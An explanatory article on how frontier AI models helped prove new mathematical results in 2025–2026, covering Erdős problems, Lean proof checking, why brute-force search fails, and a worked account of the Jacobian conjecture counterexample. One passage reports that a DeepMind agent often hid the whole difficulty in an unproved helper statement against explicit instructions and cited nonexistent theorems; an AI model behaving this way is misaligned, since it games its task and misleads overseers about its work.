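# How frontier AI models help mathematicians prove new results, and what amateurs can and cannot do with them

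## Open problems, proofs and the models now working on them

Since 2025 mathematicians have used large language models, programs that generate text, to prove new results. The most capable models at any time are called frontier models, and some are never released outside the laboratory that built them. Many of the new results are modest, but others settled questions that had occupied specialists for decades. One of these, in November 2026, was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. Sometimes an expert steered the model closely, and sometimes somebody only typed in a question and received a proof. Amateurs, meaning people who work on mathematics without research training or a research post (the line is not sharp), have also obtained new proofs, though some could not check them.

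### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

A conjecture is a precise statement that somebody thinks is true but nobody has proved. For centuries, one example was the claim that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for instance, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). Anyone can test this on small numbers, and a computer can test it on many more, but there are infinitely many odd numbers, so testing alone cannot prove it.

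A proof is a chain of steps, each following from definitions or earlier results, that covers every case at once. For example, a short proof shows that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, or 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. Those two lines of algebra cover infinitely many pairs. The three-primes conjecture needed a much longer argument. Harald Helfgott, of France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof in 2013, but it had problems, and the repaired version ran to more than 500 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

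A single counterexample, meaning a case where a general claim fails, is enough to prove the claim false. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from n = 0 to n = 39 but fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody is known to have answered. A famous example is the Collatz problem, which is whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 5, the sequence runs 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents collaborate on mathematics, still lists the problem as open. The site also has a partial result from September 2026, with a computer-checked proof, that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. Partial results like this are common,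 and they are one reason to read counts of "solved" problems with care.

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe both proving and refuting as search. Proving a statement means looking for a path to it from known facts, and refuting it means looking for a counterexample in a vast set of candidates. The search space is the set of all candidates, whether objects or arguments.

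### How a model works on a problem

An ordinary language model starts its answer at once and produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes out long working, in which it can try a special case, find that a step fails, and go back to try another approach. Its developers train it on problems with checkable answers and reinforce the working that leads to correct answers. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI staff gave an internal model a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and asked whether he was right. The model produced hundreds of pages of logic and calculation, ending with a better construction than his.

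The amount of computing a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the amount used to train it, can be adjusted. After checking that proof, OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models solved the same problem with different amounts of this computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average for the hundreds of results the company released in October 2026 at roughly three hours of thinking per result by ChatGPT Pro, its expensive consumer product. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that this takes 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000 per result, though they call the conversion very rough.

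Users can also run the same question many times. Text generation involves chance, so separate runs take different approaches, and only one needs to succeed. Failed attempts are seldom published. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a Fields Medalist, warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

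With tools, a model can run code, search the literature or send a proof to a checking program. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, the language model Gemini writes short Python programs that construct mathematical objects, and a genetic algorithm scores the programs, keeps the better ones and varies them. Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems during the first half of 2025. It improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight.

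An agent is a model that uses tools like these to work through many steps without a person prompting each one. It runs a computation, reads the output, changes its plan and continues, for days if necessary. A team of agents can divide a large job among themselves. The main benefit is feedback, because when a program crashes or a proof fails its check, the error message goes straight back to the model, which can use it in its next attempt.

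### Lean

The most important of these tools for proofs is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that software is correct, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Mathematicians use it to check proofs. No researcher can personally verify every earlier result that new work depends on, so in practice they trust authors they know and journals they respect, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck. Formalization, the translation of a statement or proof into a language such as Lean, breaks the argument into steps basic enough for a program to check. A shared library, Mathlib, holds the definitions and theorems that users have formalized, so that others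 can build on them. It dates from 2017, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

Translating proofs into a form that a computer can check used to be the slow part. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom and his colleague Bhavik Mehta needed from January to July 2022 to formalize Bloom's solution to one problem. By late 2025, Boris Alexeev reported in *Formalization of Erdős problems* turnaround times of hours with Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic. In September 2026, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code. By November, Quanta Magazine reports, the company could do it in 30 hours. That month, a computer checked the three-primes proof, 13 years after Helfgott announced it.

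The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a Lean check is much stricter than asking a second language model whether an argument looks convincing. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, a point SiliconANGLE (2026) made about one batch of OpenAI's results. They also have to decide whether the theorem matters, because Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation.

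### The Erdős problems and Thomas Bloom's website

Much of the early evidence about AI and open problems comes from a list of questions posed by Erdős, who died in 1996. He posed thousands of them, scattered across letters and more than 1,000 papers, and offered cash prizes for some, from $10 up to several thousand. Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, so in early 2023 he began collecting them on a website, erdosproblems.com, mainly for his own use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* tells the history. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure questions and leave a core of hard ones that marked the limits of knowledge. He started with a couple of hundred problems, and in the second half of 2026 the site had 565 solved and 652 open.

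Erdős sometimes wrote ambiguously, so in collecting the problems Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each one. A change in wording can make a problem easier, as happened with Problem 124. In 1996 Erdős and three colleagues made a conjecture. Shortly before his death he restated it in slightly different words, with altered assumptions, probably without noticing that the new version was easy. One night in late 2025 Alexeev ran Aristotle on the restated version and woke to a complete proof. The website has since changed its wording of the problem. The 1996 conjecture was apparently still open when Alexeev wrote.

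"Open" on the site means only that Bloom and his contributors know of no solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found published solutions that Bloom had not come across, which is useful but different from finding a new proof. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", SiliconANGLE reports, and Weil deleted it.

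In August 2025 Bloom added a comment function to the catalogue, so visitors could post partial arguments and have strangers criticize them the same day. That November Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and had nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier, posted progress on problem 1102. Tao replied that the argument had a flaw, but van Doorn successfully defended it. On a forum like this, people with an AI-generated proof and no colleagues to show it to could find readers able to judge it.

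The AI laboratories also saw the site as a ready-made test. It listed hundreds of precise questions of very uneven difficulty, whose answers could not be in a model's training data unless, as with Weil's ten, someone had published them and others had forgotten. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project wrote many of the statements in Lean so that a computer could check the answers. In January 2026 a team led by DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 of the open problems. It solved four and found old solutions to nine more. In May a separate DeepMind team reported that an agent had solved 9 out of 353, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the May team tried only problems that already had a formal statement. Both are low, and both cover only problems that no person was known to have solved.

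As a test, the list may overstate the models' ability, because most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than elsewhere, and many need little background theory. Alexeev partly agreed in 2025, but he gave more credit to the community and its well-kept collection, and expected other fields to follow once they had the same. The results that OpenAI released in October 2026 span most broad areas of mathematics, so he seems to have been right that other fields would follow, though not necessarily about the reason.

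### From July 2025 to December 2026

- July 2025: several models solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.
- October 2025: Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, uses ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method from 1983 always converges.
- January 2026: Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, both in their early 20s, obtain a solution to Erdős problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro.
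- February 2026: in a challenge called First Proof, models solve more than half of ten unpublished research questions within a week.
- May 2026: Price, Barreto, Tao and others publish a solution to Erdős problem 1196, about sets of numbers in which none divides another.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces that an internal model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946.
- July 2026: Tao publishes an explanation of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which came out of work with Anthropic's model Fable.
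- 1 August 2026: OpenAI announces ten more results, from a then unreleased model named Astra.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had posed to a model, by the count of Leech and colleagues.
- November 2026: the startup Physical Superintelligence proves the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing.
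- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the model Claude and wrote in 17 million lines of Lean.
- 4 December 2026: the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) responds to that announcement; the institute offers $1 million for a proof.

The pace surprised people who were following it closely. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might arrive in 2050.

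### Three claims to test

These events bear on three claims, one of which is that frontier models help experts prove significant results. The models plainly produce correct proofs, but how much people contribute varies widely. In October 2025, Ryu checked every answer himself and fed the correct parts back to the model, whereas seven months later the model working on the unit distance problem received little more than the question.

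Another claim is that brute-force search, which tries candidates one after another with no guide to the promising ones, fails in huge search spaces. If so, the models must be doing guided search, which uses knowledge, symmetry or learned judgement to rule out most candidates without trying them.

The most contested claim is that competence, not access, decides who benefits. Competence here is the ability to choose a problem, steer the work, check the result and explain it. Access can mean a public subscription, large computing resources or a model that the public cannot buy. OpenAI argued for competence in May 2026, writing that "Expertise becomes more valuable, not less", but it sells access and so has an interest in that view. The most famous results don't settle the question. Alpöge is both an accomplished mathematician and an employee of the company that makes Claude, so either competence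 or access could explain his proof. Cases in which someone had one advantage without the other are better evidence.

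## Why trying every possibility fails

For many mathematical questions, a computer can test a candidate answer in a fraction of a second. Brute-force search tests every candidate, which works well when the search space (the set of all candidates) is small. A four-digit lock, for example, has 10,000 combinations, and a person can try them all in an afternoon. Search spaces in mathematics are usually far bigger, because each extra choice multiplies the number of candidates.

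### How choices multiply

Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, and at each step there are 20 sensible moves, such as applying a known theorem or splitting the argument into cases. Then there are 400 ways to take the first two steps, 8,000 ways to take the first three, and 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, ways to take all 30. A billion computers that each tested a billion of these paths a second would need more than 2,000 times the age of the universe to test them all.

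Mathematicians call this growth combinatorial explosion, and faster hardware helps little. A computer a thousand times faster can search only two steps deeper in the same time, because two more steps multiply the number of paths by 400 and three more multiply it by 8,000.

The number of possible written texts grows even faster. A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. A text of 1,000 tokens fills only a page or two, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ such texts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If a theorem has a proof that short, these texts include it in many different wordings, but nearly all the others are gibberish.

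Mathematicians have always searched such spaces selectively. Chen and Jiang write that human intuition helps people focus quickly on promising regions, but can also make them miss patterns that look unpromising.

### Counting the candidates in a real case

The Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge refuted in July 2026 with Anthropic's model Fable, is a real example where the possibilities to search can be counted. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map turns (x, y, z) into (x + y², y, z), and another undoes it by subtracting y² from the first number.

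Every polynomial map has a Jacobian determinant, a polynomial calculated from the rates at which each output changes with each input. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, so points close together do not land on the same spot. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can always be undone by another polynomial map. The conjecture was that it can. A counterexample therefore needs a constant nonzero determinant and two different points that land in the same place. Writing down a map with either property is easy, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out, but getting both at once is difficult.

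Alpöge's three-variable map has both, and it fits in a single social media post. Multiplied out, its three polynomials have 16 nonzero coefficients (the numbers in front of the terms), all whole numbers no bigger than 12. Checking the map takes a few minutes of algebra. But that doesn't mean a computer could have found it decades ago by trying every possibility.

Each of the three polynomials has degree at most 7, meaning that the exponents in any term add up to 7 or less, as in x³y³z. Three variables allow 120 such terms, so a map of this kind has 3 × 120 = 360 coefficients to choose. The determinant is a sum of products of three rates of change, each of degree at most 6, so it can have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has up to 1,330 terms, and all 1,329 terms other than the constant must cancel.

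In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao compared those 1,329 cancellations with the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial and judged the map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". Even counting the coefficients of all three polynomials, there are almost four required cancellations for each coefficient.

There are infinitely many maps to try, because the coefficients can be any complex numbers. Suppose the searcher tries only whole numbers from −12 to 12. That leaves 25 options for each of 360 coefficients, or 25³⁶⁰ maps, which is about 10⁵⁰³. Suppose the searcher also knows that exactly 16 of the coefficients are nonzero, but not which ones. There are about 3 × 10²⁷ ways to place them and 24¹⁶ ways to choose their values, so about 3 × 10⁴⁹ maps remain. The billion computers, each now testing a billion maps a second, would need about 10²⁴ years.

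One objection to this argument is that the searcher needs only one counterexample and the space holds several. Reordering the variables or the polynomials, or flipping signs, gives at most 2,304 versions of Alpöge's map. Other mathematicians soon published further counterexamples, and nobody knows how many lie in this space. But the space would have to contain about 10²⁴ counterexamples, spread evenly, before we could expect the billion computers to find one within a year.

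The search is hopeless only if you ignore the structure of the space. In September 2026, van den Essen found essentially the same map by hand in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, making the simplest choice at each step. But he had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and had already seen the answer.

### When more attempts help

People run the same question through a language model many times rather than using it to enumerate candidates in order. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

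| Chance of success per try | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| one in a million | 0.1% | about 3 million |
| one in 10⁴⁹ | effectively zero | about 3 × 10⁴⁹ |

If each try succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p tries. At $100 per try, that costs $30,000 when p is 1% and $300 million when p is one in a million. So more attempts help only once p is high enough for the budget to cover the tries needed. Better training, a hint from an expert, or an observation that narrows the search might raise p to that level.

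In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated attempts help the weaker models of the time. They note that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every text some chance of appearing will eventually solve every problem. With 10,000 samples per problem, the results were more mixed. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try at each and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight models of another family, Pythia, solved none, even with 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included less computer code.

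Gemma's success rate rose from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000, an increase of more than 300 times. If the chance of success per try had been 0.02% on every problem, the formula shows that 10,000 tries would have solved about 86% of them. The model solved far fewer, so its chances must have been concentrated in a minority of problems. On most of the rest, p was so small that 10,000 tries made little difference.

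Repetition also requires a way to recognize a correct answer. Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem on a set of mathematical word problems raised the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a program had to pick the answer without knowing which was correct, by majority vote or with a scoring model, the share it got right rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. Lean removes this difficulty for formal proofs because a wrong proof fails the check.

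Those were problems with known answers. For open problems, the best evidence on repetition comes from the DeepMind team whose agent solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems in May 2026. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, let the agent work on each problem for up to 3,000 episodes. In an episode the model drafts a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises. Afterwards the team went back to the nine solved problems with a simpler agent and ran it 100 times on each. It solved all nine at least once. Grouping the runs gave a success rate that rose with the number of tries and then flattened out, much as the formula predicts. (At p = 30%, for example, one try gives 30%, three give 66%, six give 88% and ten give 97%.)

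The team then ran smaller Gemini models in the same simple loop, and these models solved none of the nine. Lean still checked their work and they could still revise it, so the difference came from the model, that is, from p.

The other 344 problems show another limit of repetition, because the tries were not really independent. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of the best failed attempts. Often the agent had left the whole difficulty in one unproved helper statement that slightly reworded the original question, even though the team had explicitly told it not to. Other attempts relied on nonexistent theorems that the agent said were in the literature. When a model keeps making the same mistake, its 3,000th episode adds much less than the formula predicts.

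### Where exhaustive computation does work

Computers have settled some famous questions by covering every case, but only after people turned each infinite question into a finite one. These successes can make brute force look more powerful than it is.

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. There are infinitely many maps, so no computer can colour them all. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof in 1976 using a finite list of arrangements of countries. If some map needed five colours, a smallest such map would contain at least one arrangement on the list. A computer ruled out each arrangement in turn. The case analysis was far too long to do by hand, as Chen and Jiang note, but somebody had to find the list before the computer could check it.

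The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is a more extreme case. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is to determine whether one can divide all the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. It is therefore impossible for all the positive whole numbers, since any such division would also divide the first 7,825.

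Finite is still not small. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups, which is more than 10²³⁵⁵. Heule and colleagues cut this down in several ways:

- They dropped numbers that could not cause trouble. If a number appears in only one triple, one can always place it last, in whichever group keeps that triple apart. Removing that triple may leave another number with only one, so the step repeats. In the end 3,745 numbers remained.
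- The two groups are interchangeable, so they fixed one number, 2,520, in the first group. This halves the work.
- They split what was left into a million cases, and each of those into thousands more, using rules of thumb to choose splits that would make the pieces easy.
- Within each piece, the program followed the consequences of each choice. If 3 and 4 are in the first group, 5 must go in the second. If 12 is also in the second, 13 must go in the first, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. When a chain of this kind ended in a contradiction, the program could discard every division that shared those choices without looking at any of them.

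The first two steps still left about 10¹¹²⁷ divisions, and the last step ruled them out while checking almost none of them individually. The calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a later check of a reconstructed version of the proof. The check took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases cover the whole space, and 2,608 days of computing time to confirm that every case fails.

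So even the standard examples of exhaustive computation are guided searches in the sense used here, because they cover every candidate by reasoning about candidates in bulk. Nobody had a comparable reduction for the Jacobian conjecture. Even a search that covered every map of degree 7 and found nothing would have left all higher degrees open. The two-variable case is still open, although calculations have confirmed it up to degree 100, according to Monash Lens.

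### Trial and error at industrial scale

One deflationary reading of the recent results is that the models have industrialized trial and error. The blog essay *Brute intelligence*, written just after the Jacobian result and subtitled "The industrialization of trying stuff", describes a model that thinks up dozens or hundreds of hypotheses, tests them, adjusts and carries on. It calls this a new form of brute force. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in the essay, was unsurprised by the news. He expects AI to find any short counterexample that people have missed because the search is tedious.

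Anthropic has not published a token count for the Jacobian counterexample, so this estimate uses the largest figure that any company has disclosed for a single result. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once and wrote approximately 130 billion tokens before they had a solution. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If the same number of tokens were spent on the Jacobian search, and every token were a complete candidate map, they would cover about one part in 10³⁸ of the smaller space, which has 3 × 10⁴⁹ maps.

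Counting tokens understates how many candidates a model can test, because a few hundred tokens of code can test billions of them. This matters for problems where the search space is already small. But blind search still fails here, because the billion computers in the earlier calculation did nothing except test candidates and would need 10²⁴ years. Someone or something must first decide which small part of the space the program should search.

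Most results took far less computation than Navier–Stokes. Leech and colleagues estimate that those in OpenAI's October release took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens each. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model used 31 million tokens to raise the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail. The model first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On the second attempt it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of them developed the key ideas, with contributions from 13 others. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. The rest checked the arguments or helped write the paper.

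This is trial and error, and most of the attempts failed. But the model was trying hundreds of ideas, each based on knowledge of the subject, rather than 10⁴⁹ possibilities. The number of attempts doesn't seem to have made the difference either. If each of the first 650 ideas had had an independent 1% chance of working, the odds of all of them failing would have been about 1 in 700. So probably either the chance was below 1% or the ideas failed for shared reasons. According to Anthropic, the model went much deeper the second time.

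The deflationary reading is more convincing about failures, because the companies say little about them. OpenAI announced ten results in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten together. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the figure as the cost of each result, and noted that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. OpenAI did give a wider total for Navier–Stokes, of about 300 billion tokens across every problem it attempted that week, which Willison priced at $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, also complains that the laboratories have disclosed little about how they got their most impressive results. It now runs its own test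 on 68 Erdős problems, with a published budget of $300 per problem.

Most attempts failed in the cases where failures are public. The success rate was roughly 9% for OpenAI's October release and 3% for DeepMind's agent in May. With rates this low, a lab with money can improve its record by making more attempts on more problems, so the word "industrialization" is fair. But the rates are still far too high for blind search, which would be expected to solve nothing.

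## How a search is narrowed: the Jacobian counterexample

A blind search would have needed about 10²⁴ years to find Levent Alpöge's counterexample, even with a billion computers and advance knowledge that exactly 16 of the 360 coefficients are nonzero. Something must have narrowed the search much further, but neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published what it was. Other mathematicians have since shown several ways to narrow the search, and the simplest need only algebra and a little calculus.

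### The conjecture and the map

Take n polynomials f₁, …, fₙ in n complex variables x₁, …, xₙ, and write F for the map they form together. Let DF be the matrix with the rate of change ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j, so that det DF is the Jacobian determinant. In these symbols, the conjecture that grew out of Keller's 1939 question is:

If det DF is a nonzero constant, then there is a polynomial map G with G(F(x)) = x for every x.

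With one variable this is easy. A polynomial whose derivative is a constant c has the form cx + d, and subtracting d and dividing by c undoes it.

Tao restates the condition geometrically. A polynomial in complex variables that is never zero must be constant, so the condition on det DF means only that the determinant is never zero. This is equivalent to F being locally one-to-one, meaning that it never sends two nearby points to the same value. According to the conjecture, F then never sends two distant points to the same value either. This is false for functions in general. For example, the complex exponential eˣ has a derivative that is never zero, but it equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2πi. Mathematicians hoped that polynomials were too rigid to behave like this.

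On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a map of three variables that does behave like this:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is easy to work out by hand at the origin, where it equals −2. It equals −2 everywhere else too, because every other term cancels when you expand it. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that somebody had checked the result in Lean by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it independently in Isabelle, another proof checker.

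Alpöge listed three points that share one image, (−1/4, 0, 0). The arithmetic is short:

| Point (x, y, z) | 1 + xy | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

One can also show, without finding any points, that the map has no polynomial inverse. Stefan Maubach pointed out to van den Essen, his former supervisor, that the third polynomial, f₃, factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If an inverse G existed, substituting it into f₃ would give a single variable. But the substitution turns the two factors into non-constant polynomials, and the product of two non-constant polynomials is never a single variable.

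### What a scaling symmetry removes

Suppose x has weight 1, y has weight −1 and z has weight −2, and the weight of a term is the sum of the weights of its factors. Then xy has weight 0, and x³z has weight 3 − 2 = 1. In Alpöge's map, every term of f₁ has weight −2, every term of f₂ has weight −1 and every term of f₃ has weight 1.

This is a symmetry. If you multiply x by λ, divide y by λ and divide z by λ², then f₁ is divided by λ², f₂ is divided by λ and f₃ is multiplied by λ. Taking λ = −1 flips the signs of x and y, which turns the second point in the table into the third. It also flips the signs of f₂ and f₃, but both are 0 at these points, so the image stays the same.

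Suppose a searcher decides at the outset to consider only maps with these weights, still of degree at most 7. Most of the 360 coefficients are then zero automatically:

| Component | Weight | Terms allowed | Number allowed | Number in Alpöge's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −2 | y², xy³, x²y⁴, z, xyz, x²y²z, x³y³z, x²z², x³yz², x⁴z³ | 10 | 7 |
| f₂ | −1 | y, xy², x²y³, x³y⁴, xz, x²yz, x³y²z, x³z², x⁴yz² | 9 | 6 |
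| f₃ | 1 | x, x²y, x³y², x⁴y³, x³z, x⁴yz, x⁵z² | 7 | 3 |

That leaves 26 coefficients to choose. There are also fewer equations. The determinant is a sum of products of three rates of change, and each product uses every component and every variable once. Differentiating by a variable subtracts that variable's weight, so every term of the determinant has weight (−2 − 1 + 1) − (1 − 1 − 2) = 0. Up to degree 18 there are 37 terms of weight 0: ten without z, then eight, seven, five, four, two and one as the power of z rises from 1 to 6. One of them is the constant, so 36 terms must cancel instead of 1,329.

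Blind guessing would still fail. With whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12, there are 25²⁶ maps of this kind, or about 2 × 10³⁶, and the billion computers would need 70 billion years to check them all. Checking only the maps with exactly 16 nonzero coefficients would take about 2,000 years. But guessing is unnecessary, because there are methods for solving 36 equations in 26 unknowns.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, add two conditions to the symmetry. Each component may contain z only to the first power, and one of its highest-degree terms must be x³z times some power of y. This leaves exactly the 16 terms of Alpöge's map. Guessing their coefficients would take the billion computers about three and a half hours. However, Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues already knew the map when they chose the conditions, and they don't explain the values of the coefficients.

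A counterexample need not have a symmetry, so assuming one could have excluded every solution. The searcher also has to choose the weights. If each of the three variables can have any integer weight from −3 to 3, there are 343 combinations, not counting the choice of weights for the outputs. There is no public evidence that either Fable or Alpöge used this symmetry.

### Three unknowns instead of 360

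The calculation by which van den Essen recovered the map by hand shows how a few choices can do most of the work. He wanted a third component that factors, so that the map could not have an inverse. Its rates of change also had to be never all zero at once, since the determinant would vanish wherever they were. The simplest polynomial with both properties is x + x²y, or x(1 + xy), and he extended it to x + x²y + x³z. He then supposed that the other two components contain z only to the first power. This makes the determinant a quadratic in z, and he dealt with its coefficients one at a time:

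- The z² coefficient vanishes if one component contains u³z and the other contains xu²z, where u can be almost any polynomial in x and y. He chose u = 1 + λxy, leaving the number λ open.
- Making the z coefficient vanish, again with the simplest choices, settles most of the rest. It leaves only λ and two other numbers unknown.
- The part without z has to be constant. This gives the two other numbers in terms of λ and then the equation 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is λ = −2/3.

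The result is Alpöge's map, apart from rescaling. Van den Essen never imposed the weights above, but all his choices respect them, so someone looking for the simplest example could arrive at the symmetry without intending to.

### Tao's explanation: three ways to factor a cubic

Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the map but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao published such an explanation on 21 July, building on a geometric one that was already circulating. Andy Jiang, a postdoctoral fellow at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, had posted a geometric version the day before and credited it to GPT.

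The story starts from multiplication. Take a linear form L = as + bt and a quadratic form Q = cs² + dst + et², where s and t are placeholders and the five numbers a to e describe the pair. Their product is a cubic:

LQ = ac s³ + (ad + bc) s²t + (ae + bd) st² + be t³

Multiplication is thus a polynomial map from five numbers to four. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of them can serve as L, with the product of the other two as Q, so three different pairs give the same cubic. A counterexample needs a map that, like this one, sends different inputs to the same output.

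Multiplying L by any nonzero number λ and dividing Q by λ leaves their product unchanged, so every factoring gives infinitely many pairs, some of them as close together as you like. Tao removes the extra pairs using the resultant, R = a²e − abd + b²c, which is zero exactly when L and Q have a root in common. The same scaling multiplies R by λ. If R is not zero, exactly one value of λ makes it 1, so requiring R = 1 keeps a single pair for each such factoring.

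With R = 1, the map is locally one-to-one. L and Q cannot share a root, because R would then be 0. If you change L and Q slightly, their roots move only slightly, so you can still tell from the product which root belongs to L. Knowing that root determines L and Q up to scaling, and R = 1 fixes the scaling. The three pairs that give the same cubic are therefore well separated from each other.

This step explains the 1,329 cancellations, which look like an enormous coincidence when you write the map out. If a polynomial map from three-dimensional complex space to itself is locally one-to-one, its Jacobian determinant is never zero. A complex polynomial that is never zero is constant, so all the non-constant terms in the determinant cancel without anyone having to arrange the cancellations one by one.

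What remains is to get a map that really does start from ordinary three-dimensional space. The pairs with R = 1 form a four-dimensional space, and no polynomial change of coordinates turns it into the ordinary one. Tao therefore takes a slice, keeping only the pairs whose product has s²t coefficient 1. The pairs in the slice satisfy two equations:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1

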